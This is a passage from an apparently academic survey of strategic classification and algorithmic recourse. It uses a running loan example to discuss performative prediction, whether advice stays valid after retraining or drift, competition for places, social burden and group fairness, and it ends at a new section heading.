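A bank can also train its model with improvement in mind. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, sort features into those that nobody can change, those that people can change to improve the target, and those that they can change without affecting it. They treat features with unknown effects as belonging to the last group. They then choose the model that minimises

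RM + λ·RI

RM is the share of wrong decisions if everyone games and nobody improves. RI is the share of people the model would refuse if everyone improved as far as was worthwhile and nobody gamed. λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is very large, the model accepts everybody.

Chen and colleagues compared this with other training methods on data about credit card default:

| Training method | Wrong decisions if everyone games | Unqualified people who could get accepted by improving |
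|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.7% | 43.7% |
| Leaving out features that people can game | 29.7% | 40.8% |
| Making the model robust to every kind of change | 36.9% | 34.6% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 29.4% | 55.5% |

The results were less clear elsewhere. On census income data, leaving out the features that people can game gave 62% of unqualified people a route through improvement, compared with 52% for Chen and colleagues' method, but it also made more errors.

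The last column measures acceptance, not whether the people accepted would repay. Chen and colleagues prove that acceptance and repayment rise together only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the relation between features and target stays the same after people respond. People may also game the model instead of improving. Gaming was easier than improvement in these experiments, and Chen and colleagues prove that if a model gives any weight to a feature that people can game, almost everyone who changes their features to get accepted will change that one.

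The threshold can also affect whether people game or improve. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, gaming takes less effort but improvement tends to raise a score further. Someone just below the threshold can pass it by gaming, while someone further down needs the larger increase. A firm that anticipates this sets a stricter threshold, and more unqualified people choose to improve. Suppose other lenders will give the loan applicant only enough cards for two record points. These are all she needs at a threshold of 5, but at 6 she also has to raise her surplus to 5⅓, which makes her creditworthy. Her total effort then rises from 2 units to 6, so she will do it only if the loan is worth that much to her. The stricter threshold also makes some people who were already creditworthy do more to get the same loan.

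### Lenders and applicants who keep adapting

These models let people respond only once. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates lenders and applicants who keep adapting to one another. Each lender is either moderate or strict. Applicants who would repay can apply as they are or spend 5 to strengthen their applications. Those who would not repay can spend 1 to fake their information or 5 to improve, after which they would repay. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. The lender earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 50 if she defaults. At first, half of the applicants are creditworthy. Strategies that do better than average become more common over time.

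In the basic version, moderate lenders cannot detect faking. Strict lenders refuse fakers, but they also refuse creditworthy people who haven't strengthened their applications, and even people who have improved. From every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried, all the lenders became strict, the creditworthy applicants strengthened their applications and the others faked. When moderate lenders could detect all faking, 96% of starting points led to moderate lenders and honest improvement.

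They regard such perfect detection as unrealistic for all lenders, so they also tried a version with recourse. In this version, strict lenders tell refused applicants how to qualify, accept those who improve, and detect any faking that follows. Moderate lenders remain easy to fool. A faker saves 4 units compared with someone who improves, but loses a loan worth 50 whenever she meets a strict lender. Improving is therefore better once more than 8% of lenders are strict.

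When the simulation began with an even mix of strategies, about 65% of lenders ended up strict and all the applicants who were not creditworthy improved. But creditworthy applicants still had the extra burden of strengthening their applications. When the simulation began with mostly moderate lenders and honest applicants, it cycled. Applicants faked more when few lenders were strict, lenders became stricter in response, and applicants went back to improving. Creditworthy applicants avoided the extra burden in these cycles.

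These results depend heavily on Couto and colleagues' assumptions that advice always works, that everyone has the means to follow it, and that everyone who follows it becomes creditworthy. They depend just as much on strict lenders detecting fakers. If strict lenders accepted fakers too, faking would always be the better choice, because it would secure the same loan for 1 unit instead of 5.

Even with recourse, lenders can end up moderate while applicants fake. This outcome is stable if more than 83% of applicants are creditworthy from the start, because lenders then lose little to fakers. It is more likely when lenders retrain faster. In one set of simulations without recourse, 30% of starting points led to this outcome when lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, and 52% did when lenders adapted five times as fast. The effect was similar with recourse.

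Faking in this model means giving false information, such as overstating one's income. A check for false information would not catch the loan applicant's unused cards, because the cards are real. To stop rewarding them, the bank would have to learn that they do not make people more likely to repay, but its old records may contain few borrowers who opened cards to get a loan.

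## Does the advice still work once people have followed it?

If the bank advises refused applicants to open credit cards, its new data will soon include many borrowers who did so, and a good number of them will have defaulted. A model trained on that data would give less weight to the credit record and more to the surplus. Suppose the weight on the surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the weight on the record falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the threshold stays at 5.

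The loan applicant also opened cards, but she reapplies after the bank has retrained its model. Her surplus is 4 and she has 6 record points, so she scores 0.9·4 + 0.1·6 = 4.2, and the bank refuses her again. Another applicant who started at (4, 4) raised his surplus by €133 instead. He is now at about (5.33, 4.67), so he scores about 5.27 and gets the loan.

The bank is right to refuse her, since she would not have repaid. But she spent 2 units of effort following its advice and gained only 0.2 points under the new weights. To reach the threshold, she now has to raise her surplus by another €84, which takes about 2.5 units. Her total effort would then be about 4.5 units, but 4 would have been enough if she had worked on her surplus from the start. Even then, her surplus would be €484, slightly less than she needs to repay.

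### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models whose use changes the data they later meet. Strategic classification is a special case. Let θ stand for a model, D(θ) for the data that arise once an institution uses it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on one person z. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

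PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θS is performatively stable if it minimises

average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θS)

The data in this formula stay the same whichever model θ the institution considers, so a bank that retrains a stable model on the data that model produced gets the same model back. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody could use those data to show that another model would be better. But another model would have produced different data and might have made fewer errors on them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model's risk is never higher than a stable model's, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that it can be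 much lower.

A bank that wants to lend only to people whose scores were at least 5 before they responded could end up with a stable model that is far from optimal. Suppose, as before, that nobody will raise her score by 2.5 or more, and that starting scores are evenly spread. With a threshold of 5, everyone who started between 2.5 and 5 opens enough cards to reach exactly 5. None of them should get a loan, so when the bank retrains its model, it raises the threshold slightly above 5. People then open slightly more cards, and the bank raises the threshold again.

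The threshold stops at 6.25. The people gathered there started between 3.75 and 6.25, half of them above 5 and half below, so refusing them all would create as many mistakes as it removed. The model is now stable, but the bank lends to everyone who started between 3.75 and 5. A threshold just under 7.5 would avoid nearly all of these mistakes, but the bank will not find it by retraining because its data do not show how people would respond to a threshold that high.

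Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model close to the optimum if people respond weakly enough and the measure of error is smooth. A count of wrong decisions, as in this example, is not smooth. They also assume that people respond only to the current model. But advice on recourse can take years to follow, so some applicants will be responding to a model that the bank has already replaced.

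Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on the past as well. In their simplest example, the outcome to predict is a single number, and the institution always predicts the last value it saw. The next value is

1 + ε·(last value) + ε·(current prediction)

where ε measures how strongly the past and the prediction affect the outcome. Each change in the prediction is then 2ε times as large as the one before. If ε is 0.4, the changes shrink by a fifth each time and the predictions settle. If ε is 0.6, they grow by a fifth each time and never settle, although 0.6 is within the limit that would be enough without the influence of the past. Brown and colleagues also analyse a more patient strategy, in which the institution keeps the same model until the responses have settled and only then retrains. This takes longer, but it can require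 less retraining when some groups learn about new rules later than others.

### Advice that stops working because people follow it

A stable model would protect applicants, but they only need the bank to keep accepting the profiles it told them to aim for. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call this performative validity in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Some of these researchers had earlier developed improvement-focused recourse.

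A company that screens applicants for software engineering interviews might advise a rejected applicant to get a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub. A degree course teaches software engineering, so later models will probably still reward the degree. GitHub activity is easy to inflate with tools that record a change to the user's code every day. If many applicants use these tools, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it.

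The formal definition assumes that the company retrains on a mixture:

new data = α·(original data) + (1 − α)·(data on rejected applicants after they followed the advice)

The retrained model is the best possible predictor for this mixture, with the same cut-off as before. Advice is performatively valid if the retrained model accepts every profile that the original model accepted, for every value of α between 0 and 1, so the advice has to keep working however many people follow it. If the original model is stable, its advice is valid. Advice can also be valid when the model isn't stable, because the retrained model can differ from the original and still accept everyone who followed the advice.

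König and colleagues prove that advice is valid if a company that already knows an applicant's present features could not better predict whether she is qualified by learning what she did in response to the advice. Advice to inflate GitHub activity fails this test. If two applicants have equally busy profiles but one used a tool to inflate hers, knowing which one did so would help the company predict who is qualified. Provided that no unrecorded factor affects more than one variable, advice can fail the test only if it tells people to change effect variables or if effect variables influence who gets which advice.

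Even advice about causes can fail because of the influence of effect variables. In a small example from the paper, half of the applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in autonomy, an unrecorded trait spread evenly from 0 to 1. An applicant is qualified if her autonomy is above 0.45 with a degree, or above 0.55 without one. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, while those with a degree are always active. The company invites anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. It therefore rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and advises them to get a degree.

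All of these people have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. A degree makes a difference only to those above 0.45, so just 18% of those who follow the advice become qualified. Everyone who follows it then looks the same as the other degree holders, of whom 55% were qualified. If these new degree holders supply a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who already had one.

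Improvement-focused recourse would avoid this mistake if it calculated each person's own chances, since it would not recommend a degree with an 18% chance of success. The version that uses averages could still recommend the degree, because 55% of people in general are qualified if they have one.

König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice about causes is always valid. The first is that the unrecorded influences on the target and its effects are drawn afresh before the second decision. Their example is a patient in a closed psychiatric ward who asks for a day outside. The ward predicts the risk of self-harm from a general score and a quick examination of the patient's mood, which depends on factors such as the weather and the choice of questions. The second condition is that the unrecorded influences stay the same and a person's new profile reveals as much about those influences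 as the old one did. The requirement about profiles holds for many common types of equation, including those that add the unrecorded influences.

Advice to change effect variables can stop working under either condition. Suppose that higher scores indicate a safer patient, and that the ward discharges anyone whose general and examination scores add up to at least 0. A patient with a general score of −1 can get out by giving answers that raise her examination score to 1. If every refused patient does this, the examination score becomes a weaker predictor of how safe a patient is, and retraining gives more weight to the general score. With enough such data, the ward refuses every patient who changed her answers and has a general score below 0.

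The theorems concern the best possible predictor, whereas the bank's score in the loan example was already wrong about applicants at (4, 6). Surplus alone determines repayment, so the best possible predictor would never have accepted them. The advice sent many people to this profile, and their defaults revealed the error.

### How much difference the type of advice makes

König and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse in five artificial settings and on a dataset of college grades. The equations in the artificial settings ranged from simple sums to cubic functions. The task for the college data was to predict students' first-year grades. The researchers took a causal graph for this data from earlier work and fitted linear equations to the records. Every setting had one cause variable and one effect variable.

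People who followed advice from counterfactual explanations or causal recourse changed the effect variable. In all five artificial settings, this made their new profiles weaker evidence of a good outcome. In one setting, the probability of a good outcome given the same features fell by 70 to 100 percentage points. The researchers then retrained each model on data that included people who had followed the advice, who made up a third of the sample. In the college data, the acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80 percentage points for both methods.

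With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates did not change in any setting, including those that meet neither of the two conditions, so the method seems to be safer than the theorems guarantee. In the cubic setting, the probability of a good outcome rose for some profiles when the program used individual calculations.

These results only cover cases where the easiest route is to change an effect variable, because the researchers set how hard each change was to make that so. Causal recourse does not always recommend changing an effect variable. In the loan example, it would recommend that the applicant who can easily get extra shifts raise his surplus, and this advice would still work after the model is retrained. The tests also assume that everyone follows the advice exactly and that the researchers know the causal graph, with no hidden common causes. A lender unsure whether a feature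 is a cause or an effect could not be sure of giving advice that still works after retraining.

### Designing the model and the advice together

König and colleagues take the original model as given and ask which advice will still work once people have followed it. A bank could instead account for the advice a model will generate when choosing that model. Avasarala and colleagues develop this approach for models that add up weighted features.

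They assume that the recommended action a maximises the person's new score minus her effort:

w·(x + Gxᵀa) − (1/κ)·aᵀCa

Here w is the list of weights and x is her profile. The matrix Gx describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and C describes how hard each change is. The number κ sets the strength of the response, so people do more when it is large. Effort grows with the square of a change, which means that the second €100 of surplus is harder to gain than the first. The solution is

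a = (κ/2)·C⁻¹Gx w

In the loan example, one more unit of surplus raises the score by 0.75 and one more record point raises it by 0.5. Dividing these by the difficulties of 3 and 1 gives 0.25 and 0.5. If κ is 2, the advice is to raise surplus by 0.25 units and the record by 0.5 points. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the advice becomes about 0.32 units of surplus and 0.1 record points, which shifts most of the effort from gaming to improvement.

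The formula doesn't include x, so everybody gets the same advice, however far they are from the threshold. This is because the advice is designed to raise an applicant's score, not to get them accepted. That aim keeps the mathematics manageable, but the advice leaves out what a refused applicant most wants to know, which is what it would take to be accepted.

The bank wants the weights that predict best after everyone has taken the recommended action. Finding them directly is hard, because the weights affect both the predictions and the data. Avasarala and colleagues therefore look for a stable model by retraining repeatedly on the data that the previous weights would produce. They prove that this works if

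κ < γ / (β·Λ)

γ measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from the best ones, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the weights change. Λ is larger when actions are easy or have large knock-on effects on other features and on the target. Under the same condition, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

They tested the approach on a partly artificial loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. With the Taiwanese records, retraining settled within a few rounds at every response strength (κ) they tried. With the loan data, it settled quickly when the response was weak but did not settle when κ was 5, 10 or 15. Moving the weights a small step each round, instead of recalculating them fully, made steady progress on both datasets.

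The theorem guarantees success only for values of κ below about 0.00000001, so it gives a bank almost no practical assurance. In the experiments, though, models that took account of people's responses had lower errors than an ordinary model, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. The stable models were also close to the best found by an extensive random search.

But in these tests, the researchers used the formula to simulate how people would respond instead of observing real applicants, and they estimated the causal effects from the same records. For the Taiwanese clients, the target was a score from another statistical model rather than actual repayment. The main comparisons also measure prediction error, not the share of people who would follow the advice and then be accepted.

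### When the world changes in the meantime

Advice can also fail when nobody games the model and the bank never retrains it. Suppose the loan applicant sets out to raise her surplus by €133, but rising prices meanwhile cut everyone's surplus by €30 a month. She ends up at about (5.03, 4.52) and scores about 4.78 under the original weights. The bank refuses her, even though she did everything it asked and could now repay the loan.

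De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem using causal models that run over time, keeping the decision model fixed while people's features follow trends. The best advice for a group of similar people stays the same if there are no trends, but otherwise depends on when they will finish acting on it. Advice for one individual is harder still, because nobody can predict her situation exactly unless chance plays no part in it.

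De Toni and colleagues argue that the applicant may not solve the problem by asking for new advice when she reapplies, because that advice would also take time to follow. Someone who has just finished a degree may learn that she now needs a 10% higher income, and the requirement may have changed again by the time she earns it.

The usual remedy is robust recourse, which adds a safety margin by requiring an action to work for every profile within a set distance of the person's own. De Toni and colleagues prove that any fixed margin is too small for some combination of trend and delay.

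Their own method replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. A program learns the trends from past data, generates many possible versions of the person's future profile, and looks for an action that works for all of them. They tested it on three datasets to which they had added artificial trends. The programs learned from the first 50 time steps. These are the shares of recommendations that led to approval in the loan data:

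| Method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest accepted profile, with a margin | 91% | 54% | 57% | 17% |
| Causal recourse for the individual, with a margin | 92% | 65% | 66% | 24% |
| Causal recourse for similar people, with a margin | 78% | 60% | 61% | 39% |
| Causal recourse with a forecast | 82% | 89% | 84% | 72% |

The forecast helped because the program recommended changing income, the feature with the trend, and the other methods did not. But the program's results at step 100 varied widely between runs, and it had no clear advantage on the other two datasets. On the reoffending data it underestimated the trend, and by step 100 a causal method with a small margin did better, at 87% against 78%. A larger margin did not always help, and on census income data it reduced the success rate of causal recourse for similar people from 97% to 54%.

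De Toni and colleagues had to invent the trends because banks rarely publish records of people who reapply. Their results show that drift can make advice fail, but not how often it does.

### More applicants than places

A bank with a fixed sum to lend, or a university with a fixed number of places, accepts the applicants with the highest scores, not everyone above a fixed threshold. Suppose the bank can make ten loans a month. Last month the lowest successful score was 5, so it advised rejected applicants to raise their scores to 5. This month twelve of them do, but eight new applicants have higher scores, so only two of the twelve can get a loan.

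Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, propose measuring this problem with recourse reliability, the acceptance rate among previously refused people who have since reached the old threshold. In this month's example it is 2 out of 12, or 17%.

The simulations ran for 50 rounds of applications. Each began with 100 people, ten of whom received a loan and left. Between eight and twelve new people joined in every later round. In one version, each refused person either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability fell over time, and it was close to zero when about half or more of the refused people acted and at least nine new people arrived per round. In versions where people could fall short of the advice or exceed it, reliability was often higher but fluctuated.

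The threshold sometimes fell in these simulations, usually when fewer people arrived than left. The advice then worked, but people had done more than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues found few combinations of settings that kept the threshold steady. They generated the applicants at random, so the simulations show how competition works but not how reliable any real lender's advice is.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, asks what a decision maker could do about this in advance. The scoring model and the share of people accepted stay fixed. The decision maker chooses whom to advise and what score each of them should aim for, allowing for the effect of everyone's changes on the threshold. The fixed share limits what any such policy can achieve. If 40% of people get a place, at most two-thirds of the 60% who were refused can get one next time, and only if they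 displace everyone who was accepted before.

Jabbari compared policies on four real datasets and two artificial ones. Advising everyone to reach the old threshold required effort from them but hardly raised the acceptance rate compared with giving no advice. Giving everyone the same higher target usually worked best for the effort involved. Personal targets could get more of the refused people accepted but required more effort from them. In one test on income data, personal targets got 51% of the refused people accepted with an average effort of 1.11, while a common target did about as well with an effort of 0.61.

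Leaving some people out also helped. In one of the artificial datasets, the program learned not to advise people who were unlikely to succeed. When Jabbari gave them advice anyway, the average cost rose from 0.148 to 0.223, but the acceptance rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%, so most of the additional effort was wasted. Yet telling some people not to try is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone should have recourse. An institution could instead tell them their chances and let them decide.

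### The same person in different circumstances

Even without trends or competition, a person's circumstances will differ between applications. Plečko and colleagues therefore divide unrecorded factors into those that stay with the person, such as ability, and those that may change, such as sleep or stress.

In their example, a student's exam score is

score = office hours + 2·ability − stress + sleep

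where office hours is 1 if she went to them and 0 if not. She passes with a score of at least 1. Ability, stress and sleep each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One student skipped office hours, and her ability was 1, her stress 1 and her sleep −1. She scored 0 and failed. Her teachers advise her to attend office hours before the resit.

If everything else stayed the same, she would score exactly 1 and pass. But her stress and sleep will be different next time. Someone who knew her ability would put her chance of passing at about 92%. The paper gives 76% because its calculation counts her ability once instead of twice. Her teachers know only that she scored 0 without office hours, which many combinations of ability, stress and sleep could explain. Based on that score alone, her chance of passing is 50%.

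These figures assume that stress and sleep follow the same pattern before the resit as before the first exam. Plečko and colleagues call this assumption post-recourse stability. If students' average stress is one standard deviation higher before a resit and their average sleep one standard deviation lower, her teachers should put her chance at only about 14%. Exam results from before anyone received advice cannot reveal such a change.

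An institution can learn more by following the same people over time. It mainly needs to know how closely a person's position relative to similar people before acting predicts her position afterwards. Plečko and colleagues express this as a number, τ, which is 1 if the relative position never changes and 0 if the earlier position gives no information about the later one. A lender without follow-up data can only try several values of τ. Plečko and colleagues did this with records of 10,459 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. As they lowered τ from 1 to 0.7, the predicted results of the same advice became more spread out, so a lender could be less sure who would cross the threshold.

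With follow-up data, a lender can estimate τ and check its assumptions. In a test with partly artificial data, records of 500 people before and after they acted were usually enough to detect that stability did not hold. Plečko and colleagues then estimated the effects of advice directly from follow-up data. This method was more accurate but required more records. All such data come from people the lender first refused, since nobody else needs to act on advice. Any analysis has to allow for this.

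### Comparing the remedies

A safety margin, a focus on causes, and a promise to honour the advice protect people against different risks. The loan example compares the first two. The table gives the applicant's score after four possible actions, first under the original rule and then after each of two changes. The last column is for a bank with limited funds that has to raise its threshold to 5.25.

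| Action | Effort | Original rule | Weights change to 0.9 and 0.1 | Everyone's surplus falls by €30 | Accepted if the threshold rises to 5.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain two record points with cards | 2 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.78 | no |
| Gain four record points with cards | 4 | 6.00 | 4.40 | 5.78 | yes |
| Raise surplus by €133 | 4 | 5.00 | 5.27 | 4.78 | no |
| Raise surplus by €167 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.58 | 5.03 | yes |

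A margin of two extra record points protects her against a fall in her surplus or a slightly higher threshold, but it gives almost no protection once the bank retrains. Raising her surplus by €133 survives retraining but leaves her no margin for bad luck. Only the last action works in every case, but it takes 5 units of effort, as much as the loan is worth to her.

Robust recourse therefore works best when the margin is in a variable that causes the outcome. It is less useful when people compete, because the threshold rises if everyone adds the same margin. A forecast can help avoid an unnecessarily large margin if the trend continues and the lender has the data to estimate it.

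These remedies leave the risk with the applicant. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that institutions measure how reliable their advice has been and tell applicants the result. This lets applicants decide whether, say, a 60% chance of a loan is worth 4 units of effort, though it doesn't improve their chances. A bank can work out that chance from its records of people who reapplied.

The guarantee that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano proposed would fully protect the applicant against retraining if she reached (4, 6) by its stated end date. It would also move the risk to the bank, which would probably lose money on her loan. The bank would therefore have a strong reason to recommend only actions that make people able to repay.

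The promise has to specify what she must do. If she must reach a given profile, the promise does not help her if she falls short because prices rose or she fell ill. If she must take a given action, such as working a certain number of extra hours, the promise still holds when she has bad luck, but the bank has to check what she did and may have to lend to her even if she still cannot repay.

When a system can approve only a limited number of people, each promise of approval leaves one fewer place for everyone else. A bank that can make ten loans a month cannot keep promises to twelve people, and if it has promised all ten loans, it must turn away new applicants however good they are. It could instead promise only some of the loans and tell other applicants that they will have to compete for the rest.

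## Who gains and who pays when people adapt to a decision system?

Advice on recourse can make a bank's decisions less accurate, even if everyone who follows it becomes more likely to repay. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compare the share of wrong decisions with and without recourse. They assume that the advice takes people exactly to the decision threshold, as most methods do.

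In the compliant case, the target changes with the features. Someone who reaches a new profile becomes as likely to repay as the people who already had it:

P(repays | old profile, new profile) = P(repays | new profile)

In the defiant case, only the features change:

P(repays | old profile, new profile) = P(repays | old profile)

Opening credit cards and leaving them unused, for example, doesn't make a person more likely to repay. Fokkema and colleagues call this the defiant case rather than gaming, because the person may be following advice in good faith.

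Suppose a group of refused applicants each have a 10% chance of repaying. Refusing them is a mistake for one in ten. If the bank considers refusing someone who would repay as bad as approving someone who would default, the best possible model approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In the compliant case, the advice raises these applicants' chance to 50%, so the bank approves them and is wrong about half. In the defiant case, the bank approves them although their chance is still 10%, so it is wrong about nine in ten.

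In an artificial example from the paper, half of the population would repay, and the best model misclassifies 12% of people (the paper rounds this to 0.1). If every refused person follows the advice, the error rises to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case, since the bank then approves everybody.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested the compliant case on real datasets, using a separate model to estimate people's outcomes after they changed their features. On census income data, with advice generated by Wachter and colleagues' method, the error of five neural networks rose from 16% to between 27% and 38%. There were exceptions, such as a model built from many decision trees, whose error fell from 15% to 5%. These exceptions are consistent with the theory, which applies only to models that are reasonably accurate about the people they refuse.

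### Is accuracy the right measure?

One could reply that accuracy does not measure what applicants gain. A correct refusal raises accuracy, although the applicant gets nothing. In the compliant case, half of the people who follow the advice repay a loan they would otherwise not have had. If the bank earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default, it breaks even on people with a 50% chance of repaying, just as it would by refusing them. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might change if applicants and institutions valued outcomes differently.

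The reply is much weaker in the defiant case, where nine in ten new borrowers default, which harms them as well as the bank. Even a 50% chance of default may be worse for an applicant than no loan. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the benefit, but applicants still have reason to care how likely they are to repay after following the advice. Fokkema and colleagues point out that existing methods for finding realistic counterfactuals do not check this. Improvement-focused recourse does check whether applicants become more likely to repay. If it raises their chance of repaying from 10% to 95%, the bank is wrong about one in twenty of them instead of one in ten, so accuracy improves.

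A bank that expects people to follow its advice may also change its rule in advance. If everyone within a certain distance of the threshold will act, the bank can move the threshold by that distance and lend to the same people as it would have without recourse. In the defiant case, the bank makes as many mistakes as before, and the borrowers have wasted their effort. In the compliant case, the bank gets safer borrowers, but some of them have to work for a loan they would previously have received without changing anything.

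### The burden on people who already qualify

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this cost to qualified people. They define the social burden of a rule as

the average, over everyone who would repay, of the least effort that gets them accepted

Someone whom the bank already accepts counts as 0.

Suppose the loan in the example is worth 3 units of effort to each applicant instead of 5. The applicant at (4, 4) would then be willing to add up to three record points, which would raise her score from 4 to 5.5. To deter her, the bank has to raise its threshold to 5.5. Another applicant, who would repay, has a surplus of €540 and five record points. Her score of 5.2 used to be enough, but the bank now refuses her unless she raises it. To deter everybody who starts below 5, the bank would need a threshold of 6.5.

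The table gives the least effort that three creditworthy applicants need at each threshold. Opening cards is the easiest route for all three.

| Applicant | Score | Threshold 5 | Threshold 5.5 | Threshold 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (5.4, 5) | 5.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Social burden | | 0.33 | 0.87 | 2.53 |

At a threshold of 6.5, the first applicant gives up because the loan is not worth 4 units to her, but the social burden still includes those 4 units.

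Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally if effort depends only on how far a person raises her estimated chance of repaying, and lowering that estimate takes no effort. Compared with the rule a bank would choose if it ignored people's responses, any rule that is more accurate after people respond puts a greater burden on qualified people. Among the rules worth considering, the most accurate one creates the largest burden.

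They think institutions should often choose something between a strict rule and a lenient one. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid organisation may use a model to decide who needs help. People in real need may find it very hard to change the features the model uses, so a strict rule would be cruel, but a lenient one would let others use up limited supplies. A university might stop asking for test scores that cost applicants hundreds of dollars if the scores improve its decisions only slightly.

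### When adapting is harder for some groups

The burden can also fall more heavily on one group. Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' burdens the social gap. One cause is that the model may give qualified members of one group lower scores than qualified members of another. For instance, an employer might treat grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness, but careful non-native speakers may make them too.

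Milli and colleagues found a difference of this kind in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The social gap therefore grew as the threshold rose, however much effort the researchers assumed it took to gain a point.

The other cause is unequal effort. If two groups have the same features but every change takes one of them κ times as much effort, then

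social gap = (κ − 1) · (burden on the group with lower costs)

If a second group of loan applicants needed twice as much effort to make the same changes, the gap between the two groups' burdens would equal the burden in the table. The gap would grow from 0.33 to 2.53 as the bank raised its threshold from 5 to 6.5.

Unequal effort also affects who gets accepted. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study an institution that must apply the same rule to both groups, as the law often requires when groups differ by race or sex. They assume that people never become better qualified by changing their features. Their example is test preparation that raises a student's exam score but does not prepare her for university.

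Suppose again that the loan is worth 3 units and that the bank wants to lend only to people whose scores were at least 5 before they responded. Members of the low-cost group can add up to 1.5 to their scores before the effort exceeds the value of the loan. Members of the high-cost group, who need twice the effort for the same increase, can add only 0.75. To get every decision right, the bank would need a threshold of 6.5 for the low-cost group and 5.75 for the high-cost group. If it chooses 6 for both, it wrongly accepts low-cost applicants who started between 4.5 and 5 and wrongly refuses high-cost applicants who started between 5 and 5.25.

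Hu and colleagues prove that any rule the institution might sensibly choose can wrongly accept people only from the low-cost group and wrongly refuse people only from the high-cost group. The sizes of the groups can affect how the mistakes are divided. If the starting scores in the loan example are evenly spread and the low-cost group is larger, the bank makes the fewest mistakes with a cutoff of 6.5, and all of them are refusals of qualified people in the high-cost group.

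Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy for the high-cost group can leave both groups worse off. This can happen in the loan example. If the high-cost group is larger, the bank starts with a threshold of 5.75. A subsidy that halves the effort this group needs to raise a score by a given amount makes the two groups alike, so the bank moves to 6.5 and gets every decision right. Only the bank gains, leaving aside what the subsidy costs. A subsidised applicant who started at 5.5 used to need 1 unit of effort and now needs 2, and members of the other group also have to do more or lose their loans.

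### Equal acceptance rates and unequal recourse

A model can accept two groups at the same rate and still make recourse much harder for one of them. Karimi and colleagues give an example with a single feature that averages 0 in both groups but varies more in one. The model accepts anyone with a value of at least 0, so it accepts half of each group. If the variances are 1 and 10, refused people are on average about 0.8 from the threshold in one group and 2.5 in the other.

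Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, propose a separate fairness condition for such cases. They train a model to make as few errors as possible, provided that

|average distance for refused people in group A − average distance for refused people in group B| ≤ ε

where distance means how far a person is from the nearest accepted profile and ε is the largest difference that the institution will tolerate. They report that they could reduce the difference while keeping the models accurate.

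Gupta and colleagues justify equalising recourse by arguing that an institution could otherwise offer one group only token recourse. For example, a bank might tell some refused business owners to take an inexpensive money-management course and tell others to double their net worth. Critics might object that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people. Gupta and colleagues reply that this objection assumes the original standard was right, when it may itself reflect past disadvantage.

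But equal distances do not guarantee equal effort. Gupta and colleagues do not restrict recourse to changes that people can make, and Karimi and colleagues suggest equalising the effort of an action rather than the distance. The direction of the change also matters. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* repeatedly applies Gupta and colleagues' method in a simulation. At first, refused people had to raise one of their two features to be accepted, but after 15 rounds they had to lower both.

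The average effort among refused people also doesn't show how many people a bank refuses. Suppose it refuses 100 out of 1,000 people in one group and 500 out of 1,000 in another, and each refused person needs 2 units of effort. Recourse is equal by Gupta and colleagues' standard. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues multiply the average effort by the share of people refused, which gives 0.2 for the first group and 1 for the second.

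Barrainkua and colleagues also calculate the social burden for each group, because some people the bank refused were already qualified, and their effort only makes up for the bank's mistake. Their training method, MISOB, aims to reduce the burden on the worst-affected group. This is a better aim than closing the gap between groups, which a bank could do by making recourse harder for the group that has it easier. MISOB does not require data on group membership, and they report that on real datasets it lowered the burden for every group without reducing overall accuracy.

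### Fairness rules and the incentive to improve

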